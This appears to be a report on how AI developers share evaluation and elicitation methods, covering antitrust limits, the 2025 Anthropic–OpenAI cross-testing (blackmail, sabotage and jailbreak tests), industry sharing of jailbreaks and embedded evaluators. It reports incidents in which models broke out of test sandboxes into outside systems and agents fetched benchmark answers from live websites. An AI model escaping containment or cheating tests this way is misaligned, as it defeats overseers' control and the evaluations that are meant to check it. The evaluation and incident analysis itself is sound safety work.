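The antitrust exemption had still not become law. At the start of December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still circulating language on chip exports for the final bill. Days later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had approved the chip measures and expected to release the full package soon. No published text yet showed whether the package would include the antitrust exemption. If Congress leaves the exemption out and doesn't pass the separate bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

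### Secrets, contracts and terms of service

An antitrust exemption would not affect the other legal limits on sharing, most of which developers control themselves.

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A list of failed methods can qualify, since knowing what doesn't work saves a competitor time and money. Publishing the information permanently ends the protection, but sharing it under a confidentiality agreement does not. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer private exchange to publication, even for methods its engineers would willingly give away.

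Receiving a secret is risky too. If B looks at A's scaffold and later sells a product with a similar one, B may have to convince a court that its engineers developed theirs independently. B's lawyers might prefer that the engineers never see A's scaffold. Some confidentiality agreements address this with a "residuals clause", which allows the recipient's staff to use whatever they remember without notes. Such a clause suits evaluation know-how because much of it is in people's heads, but a developer with valuable methods might refuse to sign one for the same reason.

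Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build competing models, which could hinder good elicitation. The experiments with password-locked models showed that fine-tuning depends on excellent worked answers, and a rival's stronger model would be an obvious source of them. Using that model without permission might breach the terms even if the fine-tuned copy never left the test machine. But a developer can always grant permission. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms, it told *Wired* that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

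### Law or choice

Antitrust law is probably only a small part of why developers share so little about their methods. It can't explain why they don't publish more, because publishing requires no agreement with a competitor. This includes the five companies whose safety frameworks said nothing about elicitation. The law also hasn't prevented all private exchange, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some safety information under a written agreement.

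The law may still deter some sharing. Triple damages, the small number of competitors and the withdrawal of older guidance could all lead a cautious lawyer to advise against it, and companies rarely announce that they dropped a project on legal advice. Supporters of the Schiff-Banks bill say uncertainty about antitrust law deters cooperation, but none of those quoted in the press release names an exchange a company abandoned because of it. One of them, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", which suggests he thinks some of the silence is voluntary.

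The legal obstacle is greatest for agreements to slow down, and it is also serious for sharing results on unreleased models and for common tests with binding consequences. It looks small enough for settings, failed prompts and ways to check a grader that two willing developers could deal with it through a careful contract and perhaps a business review. If Congress passes the exemption and developers still don't share these things, antitrust law will no longer be a convincing explanation.

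## Case reports of cooperation between developers

The law leaves developers some room to share test methods, and a few have begun to cooperate. Two developers have tested each other's models, six have signed an agreement to share safety information, and some outside evaluators now work with more than one company. Most published accounts come from the participants. These accounts can prove that a kind of cooperation is possible, and they often reveal unexpected practical problems. But they can't show how often cooperation succeeds, because companies may not report the attempts they abandon.

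### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models. Both companies used the public API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run.

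OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models. They shared their findings with each other before publishing them on 27 August, to avoid major misunderstandings. Each company used its own tools, with few changes. OpenAI could read the Claude models' reasoning and quoted it at length, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company tested an unreleased model, so the exercise could not affect a release decision.

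Anthropic's most laborious test used a Claude-based agent that played the user and invented the situations, while another copy of Claude scored the conversations. Each average score covers about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. On most measures, o3 matched or outperformed the Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The ranking depended partly on the auditing agent, because o3 no longer did better than the Claude models when Anthropic ran a different agent 50 times on each model.

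OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy without web access. They made few false statements as a result, but on questions about real people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. OpenAI also used 13 simulated situations, designed with Apollo Research, that give a model an incentive to deceive or to sabotage its work. It ran each situation 100 times per model and found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's.

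### Tests that suited one company's models

The two reports are more informative about the tests than about the models. Most of the tests had features that helped or hurt one company's models:

| Test | Source of the distortion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated conversations | A text-only scaffold optimised for Claude | GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts |
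| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios | Written with Claude's known faults in mind, then modified for o3 and o4-mini | The rates for o3 (9%) and o4-mini (1%) are not comparable with those of other models |
| SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's test of hidden sabotage | The scaffold discarded private reasoning after each turn | Probably understated what o3 and o4-mini can do |
| OpenAI's test of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) | The automatic grader often misjudged subtle refusals | Made the Claude models look less safe |
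| OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions | Human testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models | May have made the Claude models look safer |
| OpenAI's maths tutor test | OpenAI left out a type of instruction that Claude doesn't support | Understated OpenAI's models, since adding it raised o3 above 0.98 |

On SHADE-Arena, the Claude models were much better at sabotage than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic attribute most of the difference to an elicitation problem: their own infrastructure lost the OpenAI models' reasoning. They knew about the problem in 2025 but didn't have the software to fix it, so working code would have helped them more than advice. OpenAI similarly wanted more general scaffolding and standardisation for future rounds, though it found the tests fairly easy to run. A year later, the same loss of reasoning was one of the two causes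 of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI read a large number of the responses its jailbreak grader had marked as failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. The grader had made mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude, whose refusals tended to be less blunt. OpenAI would have had less reason to notice these errors if it had tested only its own models.

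Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models, and the table shows why. Companies gain little by publicising faults in their own methods, so these admissions are more credible than most self-reported findings. In the case of the jailbreak grader, the correction also favoured a competitor.

The exercise covered alignment, so it provides little evidence about whether rivals would share their methods for testing weapons-related abilities. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they require substantial logistics and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would scale better. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, nevertheless hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica.

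### The dispute over access to Claude

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude after the tests ended but before the companies published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic said it did so because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had reportedly also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

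TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or, without approval, to train a competing model. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety. Both companies may have had a point, because comparing how two models respond to a user who mentions self-harm is a safety test, but the results also help OpenAI improve a competing product. Anthropic makes an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but OpenAI described what it had been doing as benchmarking, so the exception works only if the companies agree on what counts as benchmarking.

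The dispute did not end the joint exercise, but by then little work remained except publication. The episode suggests that developers should agree in writing on what counts as a safety test before they give each other access to their models.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum may share

The Forum's March 2025 agreement is broader because all its member companies signed it. As of May 2026, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data; threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that would help someone develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

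None of the categories is specifically for evaluation methods, but some methods fit into them. In the invented example of testing whether a model can find software faults, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards counts as a vulnerability, and the model's ability to find faults without help counts as a capability of concern. The scaffold, the failed prompts and the method for checking the grader don't clearly fit any category. The tester's company might send the scaffold to another member to explain how it discovered the ability, but sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

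The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways recipients may use shared information, including to inform safety and security evaluations. A company that receives a jailbreak can therefore add it to its own tests. The agreement seems better suited to sharing evaluators' findings than their methods.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on biology and hacking prompts with both good and bad uses. These datasets are the closest the agreement has come to shared test methods. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier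 developers, and to distribute some materials that are too sensitive to publish.

In May the Frontier Model Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. It gave no examples, and neither document says how many exchanges took place, which of the six companies contributed, or how often. This secrecy may make members willing to share, but it leaves outsiders with only the Forum's word that the agreement works.

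The Forum considers the narrow scope an advantage because it brings together the teams that work on a particular risk. Its director also sees legal uncertainty as an obstacle, and in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export controls and antitrust law. Export controls matter because the members have staff and offices in many countries.

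### State institutes as intermediaries

Government institutes can also act as intermediaries between developers. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI said the British and American institutes could help with common scaffolding and standards.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, proposes that the institute work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute draws on three years of testing frontier models and says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

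The institute therefore probably must rely on developers to volunteer information about their elicitation. It can also pass on general lessons more easily than specific ones. For example, it could advise all developers to preserve a model's reasoning between steps without revealing which company had not done this in its test. A scaffold tuned to one company's model would be much harder to disguise and less useful to other developers.

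The same approach can work between countries. UK AISI reports that the institutes in NAAIMES used their 2026 meeting in Seoul to demonstrate tools and discuss problems they had met in evaluating AI agents. The network completed its first best-practice document at the same time. An institute can describe a problem at such a meeting without sharing a developer's confidential material, which makes these meetings relatively safe for developers. However, institutes are likely to leave out the details that another team would need to reproduce a result.

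### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they might be needed. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but that summer's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. Apollo stood to benefit from the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing seems right.

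An embedded evaluator can also see which prompts the developer's testers discard, and ask why a transcript looks strange to them.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They want embedded evaluators to be open about their methods and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Reporting these disagreements would be especially useful for detecting elicitation gaps.

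Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, does not appear to meet the condition on other business. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a second arrangement, with METR. Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside evaluator:

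| Level | Example | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must give permission |
| Middle | None named | More information | The evaluator |
| Highest | METR | Nearly what an employee sees | METR, except for a few kinds of confidential detail |

At the highest level, Anthropic can ask METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms come close to a promise of non-interference, which Stelling and colleagues found in none of the twelve safety frameworks in 2025. The reported examples of what Anthropic can remove do not include evaluation methods, so METR may be able to publish a good deal about them. SecureBio has much less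 freedom, and it works on biology, where the methods are probably most hazardous.

Publication also matters because readers can't repeat an evaluation that depends on inside access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.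 He still hopes the programme will lead to fuller access.

METR now has an agreement with each of the two rivals. If one company's tests discard a model's reasoning and the other's preserve it, METR may be one of the few organisations that can notice the difference. But the reported terms with Anthropic mostly cover what METR can publish, not what it can tell a competitor in private. The agreements are only weeks old, so there is more evidence about the access promised than about what evaluators have learned from it. The companies still control much of the process. NPR found that AI companies have more power than the outside evaluators who assess them, and that evaluators work without uniform rules.

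### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, because somebody had accidentally given them internet access. Axios adds that every major AI lab had reported a recent cyber incident.

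METR investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research and then began to investigate Anthropic's. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposed to read transcripts, interview staff and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR could use what it learned from the first investigation in the second, so some know-how probably carried over without OpenAI having to teach a competitor.

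These investigations depended on the companies' consent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that the investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

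The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal obligation to report, and it considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses. GovAI's evidence shows the weakness of relying on voluntary disclosure alone. The two positions are partly compatible, because a law could require a company to report a serious incident while protecting the technical advice it gives to other developers. The Forum's agreement might need a small extension to cover misconfigured tests, because its first category covers flaws in models and these are flaws in the harness.

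Another incident occurred in October, despite publicity about those in the summer. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to get the answers from Epoch AI's live website, and went back to it after the firm redirected them to a copy. Both organisations published reports in November. Trajectory disclosed its own failures, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

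Neely argues that each organisation was more open because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, but that pressure exists only if the affected party notices the intrusion and is willing to talk about it. A developer whose test goes wrong entirely within its own systems does not face it.

A general warning that agents may leave the test environment helps only if each team acts on it. A supplier that runs tests for several developers can build the precaution into every test, but it can also repeat a mistake in every test. Suppose four developers each build their own test environment, and each environment independently has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. The chance that at least one has a fault is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, and the chance that all four do is 0.01%. If all four instead use one supplier's environment with the same 10% chance of a fault, there is a 10% chance that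 all four are affected. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 in either case, but with a shared supplier failures are less frequent and each one affects all four developers.

A specialist supplier may well make fewer mistakes than four separate teams, and once it finds a fault, it can fix every customer's environment. But its customers lose an independent check. If the supplier's harness discards a model's reasoning, two developers could get similarly low scores and take the agreement as confirmation that the scores are accurate.

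## The record of shared repositories and open competitions

Publishing a shared test environment lets outsiders look for its faults. Researchers have published harnesses, tasks, results and transcripts for years, and at least one evaluator has let outsiders compete to get the best performance from AI models. This record is easier to check than developers' accounts of their private dealings, since anyone can download most of the material. But it mostly covers harmless tasks and models that are already on sale.

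### One task through Inspect

UK AISI now develops its open toolkit, Inspect, with Meridian Labs. The Inspect guide includes a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise where the player must find a secret piece of text, the flag, on a computer.

The tester starts with a dataset, a table in which each row holds one exercise and its correct flag. For each row, Inspect sets up a sandbox, an isolated container where the model's commands can't harm the tester's machine, and copies in the exercise's files. The solver then produces an answer. Here the solver is a built-in scaffold in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the output. The tools run shell commands and Python code. The model can submit up to three answers, and the run ends after 30 messages. The scorer then checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag.

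According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect logs the task, model, settings and token use, along with the input, output and score for each exercise. Testers can read the transcripts in a viewer or, according to UK AISI's *Analysis*, scan them for misconfigured environments, refusals and evaluation awareness. A command listed in UK AISI's *inspect log* removes chosen exercises from the totals of a finished run, so anyone who relies on a total should check whether any exercises were excluded.

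Because the parts are separate, a second team can keep the dataset and the scorer, replace the built-in scaffold with Claude Code, and compare the results exercise by exercise. However, the code doesn't include the reason for the 30-message limit. If a newer model needs 60 messages, every team that reuses the task unchanged will underestimate that model. Sharing a default saves teams from tuning elicitation for each model, but it may lower scores. In an early account of its practice, UK AISI reported that it had to tune each model separately, because some responded well to worked examples in the prompt and others were sensitive to different settings.

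### What the public projects share

Five public projects share different parts of an evaluation:

| Project | Tasks | Methods | Results and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Standard language-model benchmarks | Prompts and scoring code | Stay with the user |
| Inspect and Inspect Evals | Over 200 ready-made evaluations | Scaffolds, tools and graders | Stay with the user |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine agent benchmarks | Harness and scaffolds | Published, with the transcripts encrypted |
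| Every Eval Ever | None of its own | Settings, where known | Published, some of them item by item |
| Petri | Starting instructions for simulated conversations | An auditing agent and a grader | Stay with the user |

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built its harness for models that answer questions in text. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates simulated conversations like those in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. Inspect Evals is a collection of tasks for Inspect. By the time UK AISI launched the collection, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect itself. UK AISI said the contributors included frontier labs and other state institutes.

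The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, is the only one of the five that publishes tasks, scaffolds and complete transcripts together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The leaderboard's website now shows 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it studies reliability.

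Every Eval Ever collects other people's results and converts them to a common format. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that by May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 overall scores, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A team could look up a model's score but could rarely find out how to reproduce it, because the original testers recorded so little about their runs. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the token limit, and 98% of all entries omit the service or software that ran the model.

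Item-level results are more useful. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, took 29,923 runs from the Princeton leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and asked how far its rankings would survive a change of tasks or scaffold. They split the variation in results into parts. Let M be the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the variance due to some models suiting some tasks, S the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds, and E what remains. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

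M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t·s)),

where 1 is perfect. Suppose M, T and S are all 1 and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. Adding tasks without end raises it only to 0.67, because S/s doesn't shrink. Going from two scaffolds to four, with the same 50 tasks, raises it to 0.78.

The real data behaved similarly. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99), but the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, a problem Hardy and colleagues also identify. Public collections have plenty of tasks, so they would probably gain more from developers' scaffolds than from many more benchmarks.

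### Why the faults took so long to surface

Audits have found many faults in well-known benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, was broken. In June, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems.

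OpenAI had itself released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, as a human-checked selection from an older benchmark. The problems were public, yet the audit came 18 months later. Part of the explanation is that weak models hide broken tasks. If a fraction f of the tasks can't be passed, and a model solves a fraction a of the sound ones, then the share of its failures that come from broken tasks is

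f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a)).

Of the 500 problems in the set, 138 (27.6%) were audited, and 82 of those (59.4%) were broken, so f, the share of broken problems in the full set, was at least 0.164. If a model solves 20% of the sound problems, about 20% of its failures come from broken ones, and a tester who reads a few failed transcripts will mostly see the model's own mistakes. If it solves 90% of the sound problems, 66% of its failures come from broken ones.

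The same thing seems to have happened with CORE-Bench Hard, which asks models to reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 77.8% with the automatic grader and 95.5% with manual scoring. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the grader had rejected eight correct solutions. Princeton University then declared the benchmark solved.

Some faults raise scores instead, and these are harder to spot from a total because success looks normal. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts and found eight cases in which an agent had found the answers to AssistantBench, a web research test, online. The search also showed that a scaffold in the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer service test, included actual test questions among its worked examples. The file was public, but Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only after paying for the runs,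 and had to discard the results.

Total scores can also hide faults. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the answers one by one with the official records. On one benchmark, the official record for the model Pythia consisted of empty answers scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. On another, the two runs used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. Someone who saw only the total scores would have attributed either discrepancy to chance.

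FrontierMath is a different case, because Epoch keeps most of the problems private and few outsiders could have checked them. Publication might not have helped much, since it takes a strong mathematician to find a mistake in a research-level problem, and someone still has to pay people to audit a published test. Developers may also have little incentive to look for faults. A fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, so no developer complains, and a developer that benefits from a leak has no reason to report it.

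### Palisade's open competitions

Unlike audits, which improve the test, competitions can improve the elicitation method. Hacking is an obvious subject for a competition because outsiders have often elicited more capability from models than the original testers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions third parties who reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. On one public set of hacking exercises, published results with GPT-4o had reached 40% before a team at Palisade Research spent five weeks on elicitation and got 92%.

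In March 2025 Palisade and Hack The Box, a hacking training company, ran two capture-the-flag competitions that anyone could enter. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes them. The first had 20 challenges, a 48-hour time limit and a $7,500 prize pool. Palisade chose cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that needed no contact with other machines, and set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge.

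| Agent | Origin | Solved, of 20 | Rank among all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | In-house | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | Frontier lab | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | In-house | 14 | 66 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one Petrov and Volkov draw, that these results are a sign of "the power of crowdsourcing". Palisade's custom agent did worse than most of the outsiders' agents, but Palisade's other entry, the ordinary Claude Code with a prompt about hacking competitions, solved as many challenges as the best outsider. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so the set was also too easy to show which of them was best.

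The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger, with 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges over six days. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents between them. CAI, the outside team, solved 20 challenges and came 859th, in roughly the top tenth. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade knew that its agents had done worse because about two thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine, which its harness couldn't do. Palisade could presumably have found this limitation beforehand by reading the rules.

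Petrov and Volkov also estimate that the AI agents could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. They say the agents could do this "reliably", although their measure is a 50% success rate.

The study has several weaknesses as a test of crowdsourcing. Teams chose their own models, so a difference between two agents may come from the model instead of the method. Recruitment was difficult, and none of the nine security startups Palisade invited accepted, perhaps because they had other ways to impress customers. CAI, the one startup that took part, volunteered without being asked. The prize money also understates the cost. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, which is $25,000 at $50 an hour. Imperturbable, which took one person 17 hours, solved the same number of challenges in the first event.

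The competitions also shared scores more than methods. Petrov and Volkov describe some of the designs. For instance, Imperturbable's developer stopped the model from guessing flags by their likely meaning and made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy. They don't describe the design of FCT, the one entry from a frontier lab, so other teams learned little from it except that a score of 19 was possible. An organiser could make the prize conditional on publishing the scaffold, though some teams would then stay away.

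An open competition can't use an unreleased model or hazardous biology questions, though safety decisions most need good elicitation in those cases. It works best as a check on tests of released models, and $7,500 is cheap for that, even if the real cost was several times higher.

### A record that another team could use

None of these projects systematically collects what a team learned while developing its final method. A useful record would contain the fields below, which are filled in for the invented test of finding software faults, where the model solved 9 of the 24 programs the tester had held back.

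| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The developer's own security team | Tester |
| Question | Could a user of the public service find known faults? Restrict access above 50% | Tester |
| Model and access | Exact version, normal safeguards, no further training | Harness |
| Tasks | 100 small programs: 4 for experiment, 72 for tuning, 24 held back | Tester |
| Scaffold and prompt | Code version, tools to compile, run and take notes, full wording | Harness |
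| Limits | One attempt, 2 million tokens and 8 GB of memory per program | Harness |
| Scoring | Original crashes, repaired copy doesn't. Ten failures rechecked by hand | Both |
| Item-level results | 9 solved, 12 wrong conclusions, 1 refusal, 1 out of tokens, 1 out of memory | Both |
| Transcripts | All 24 read. No cheating, one remark that the task looked like a test | Tester |
| Failed attempts | Three changes kept, two dropped (see below) | Both |
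| Cost | $1,824 in model fees, 70 hours of staff time | Both |
| Reason for stopping | Deadline. The last change gained one program | Tester |
| Who may see it | Settings and scores: public. Transcripts: other developers | Tester |

For the failed attempts, the tester lists every method she tried on the 72 tuning programs:

| Change, in order | Solved, of 72 | Cost | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 11 | $144 | Starting point |
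| Repair the instructions that the scaffold had cut off | 18 | $144 | Yes |
| Tell the model that the task is a security review | 23 | $144 | Yes |
| Ask for a list of suspicious functions first | 22 | $144 | No |
| Double the token allowance | 28 | $288 | Yes |
| Have two copies criticise each other | 29 | $864 | No |

The final run on the 24 held-back programs cost $96, about 5% of the total. The two methods she dropped cost $1,008, or 55%. A normal report would mention neither method, but another team with a similar model could skip both if it knew she had dropped them.

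A difference of one program out of 72 could easily be due to chance, so the record should also list which programs each dropped method solved. If the list of suspicious functions led to solutions for five programs that no other method solved, a team that can make several attempts might use it for one of them. A different model may also respond differently, so the record has to name the exact version.

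Every Eval Ever already covers most of the factual fields. But each of its records describes a single run, so a dropped method would appear as an unrelated result, if at all. Batzner and colleagues also acknowledge that cost is still hard to work out from their format. They deliberately accept incomplete records, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. That seems right for the harness fields, which a program can fill in from whatever the log contains. But a month later, no program can reconstruct the failed attempts or the reason for stopping, so a repository for elicitation should probably require those two and accept gaps in the rest.

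### Keeping shared tasks usable

There are several ways to share a test while limiting the risk of contamination.

The organiser can keep the tasks private and ask teams to submit their scaffolds. It then runs each scaffold on tasks the team has never seen and returns a score. This guards against methods that work only on familiar tasks, but it makes faults in the tasks harder to find, so the organiser needs a way to let outsiders check them. One option is to retire a random part of the set each year and publish it. If 15 of 50 retired tasks from a set of 300 turn out to be faulty, the fault rate for the whole set is probably between 18% and 42%.

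Authors who publish a task can add a marker string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, the task file was almost certainly in its training data. The marker doesn't help if a developer doesn't look for it, or if someone discusses the task on a forum without copying the string.

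The Princeton team encrypts its transcripts for a similar reason. Anyone can download the decryption script, so the encryption stops web crawlers that collect training data, but not a person who wants to read the transcripts.

With gated access, the organiser checks who is requesting the material. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it for a test of chemical and biological misuse. They published the scores on each question and the scripts for reproducing their analysis, but put the dangerous prompts and answers under controlled access. Other researchers can check the statistics without seeing the dangerous material, though they would need access to judge whether a question was flawed.

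### Who pays for upkeep

Software that tests AI models stops working unless someone maintains it. Kapoor and colleagues found that one change to OpenAI's programming interface broke several scaffolds at once, and that some providers replaced a model with a different version under the same name without telling anyone.

Maintaining the Inspect Evals repository became more work as it grew. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe eight months of maintaining more than 70 contributed evaluations, partly with volunteers organised into five-week groups. The collection then grew to over 200 evaluations. In May 2026 the repository stopped accepting new evaluation code because, according to its *About the Register* page, maintaining quality and compatibility in one package "was not sustainable". Contributors now keep their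 code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals links to a fixed version.

This arrangement shifts the work to the authors, many of whom will have moved on to other projects within a year. Any faults in a frozen version also remain until the author submits an update. For the older evaluations, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* asks people who find a fault to upload the logs that demonstrate it, and accepts code only from preapproved contributors. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection, can therefore learn about faults from many people without having to review code from all of them.

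Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs and nobody has enough reason to build alone. So far governments, foundations and universities have paid for much of it. The Princeton leaderboard's funders include the foundations Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI and Google contributed free use of their models. Even so, the team skipped one combination of model and benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000.

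Developers could easily afford such sums, and they benefit when someone else finds the broken tasks. Companies that fund a leaderboard ranking their own models could influence which tests it includes, but a common fund with an independent manager would reduce that risk. The money would be better spent on maintenance than on new benchmarks, which researchers produce anyway because they can publish papers about them.

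## Written protocols and what evaluators agree on

A repository can provide code and results, but a team that downloads them still has to decide what to try first, what to record and when to stop. Several organisations have written guidance on these decisions. Most of it is advisory, but one document is a European code backed by law. The documents show what experienced people recommend, but they rarely include evidence that following the recommendations closes an elicitation gap.

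### METR's three kinds of failure

METR wrote its elicitation guidelines in 2024 for evaluators who want to know what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work by a user, someone who steals the model, or the developer's own staff, but who don't have time to do all that work before the release. Under the guidelines, evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the failures that remain, and treat each one according to how easily someone could fix it.

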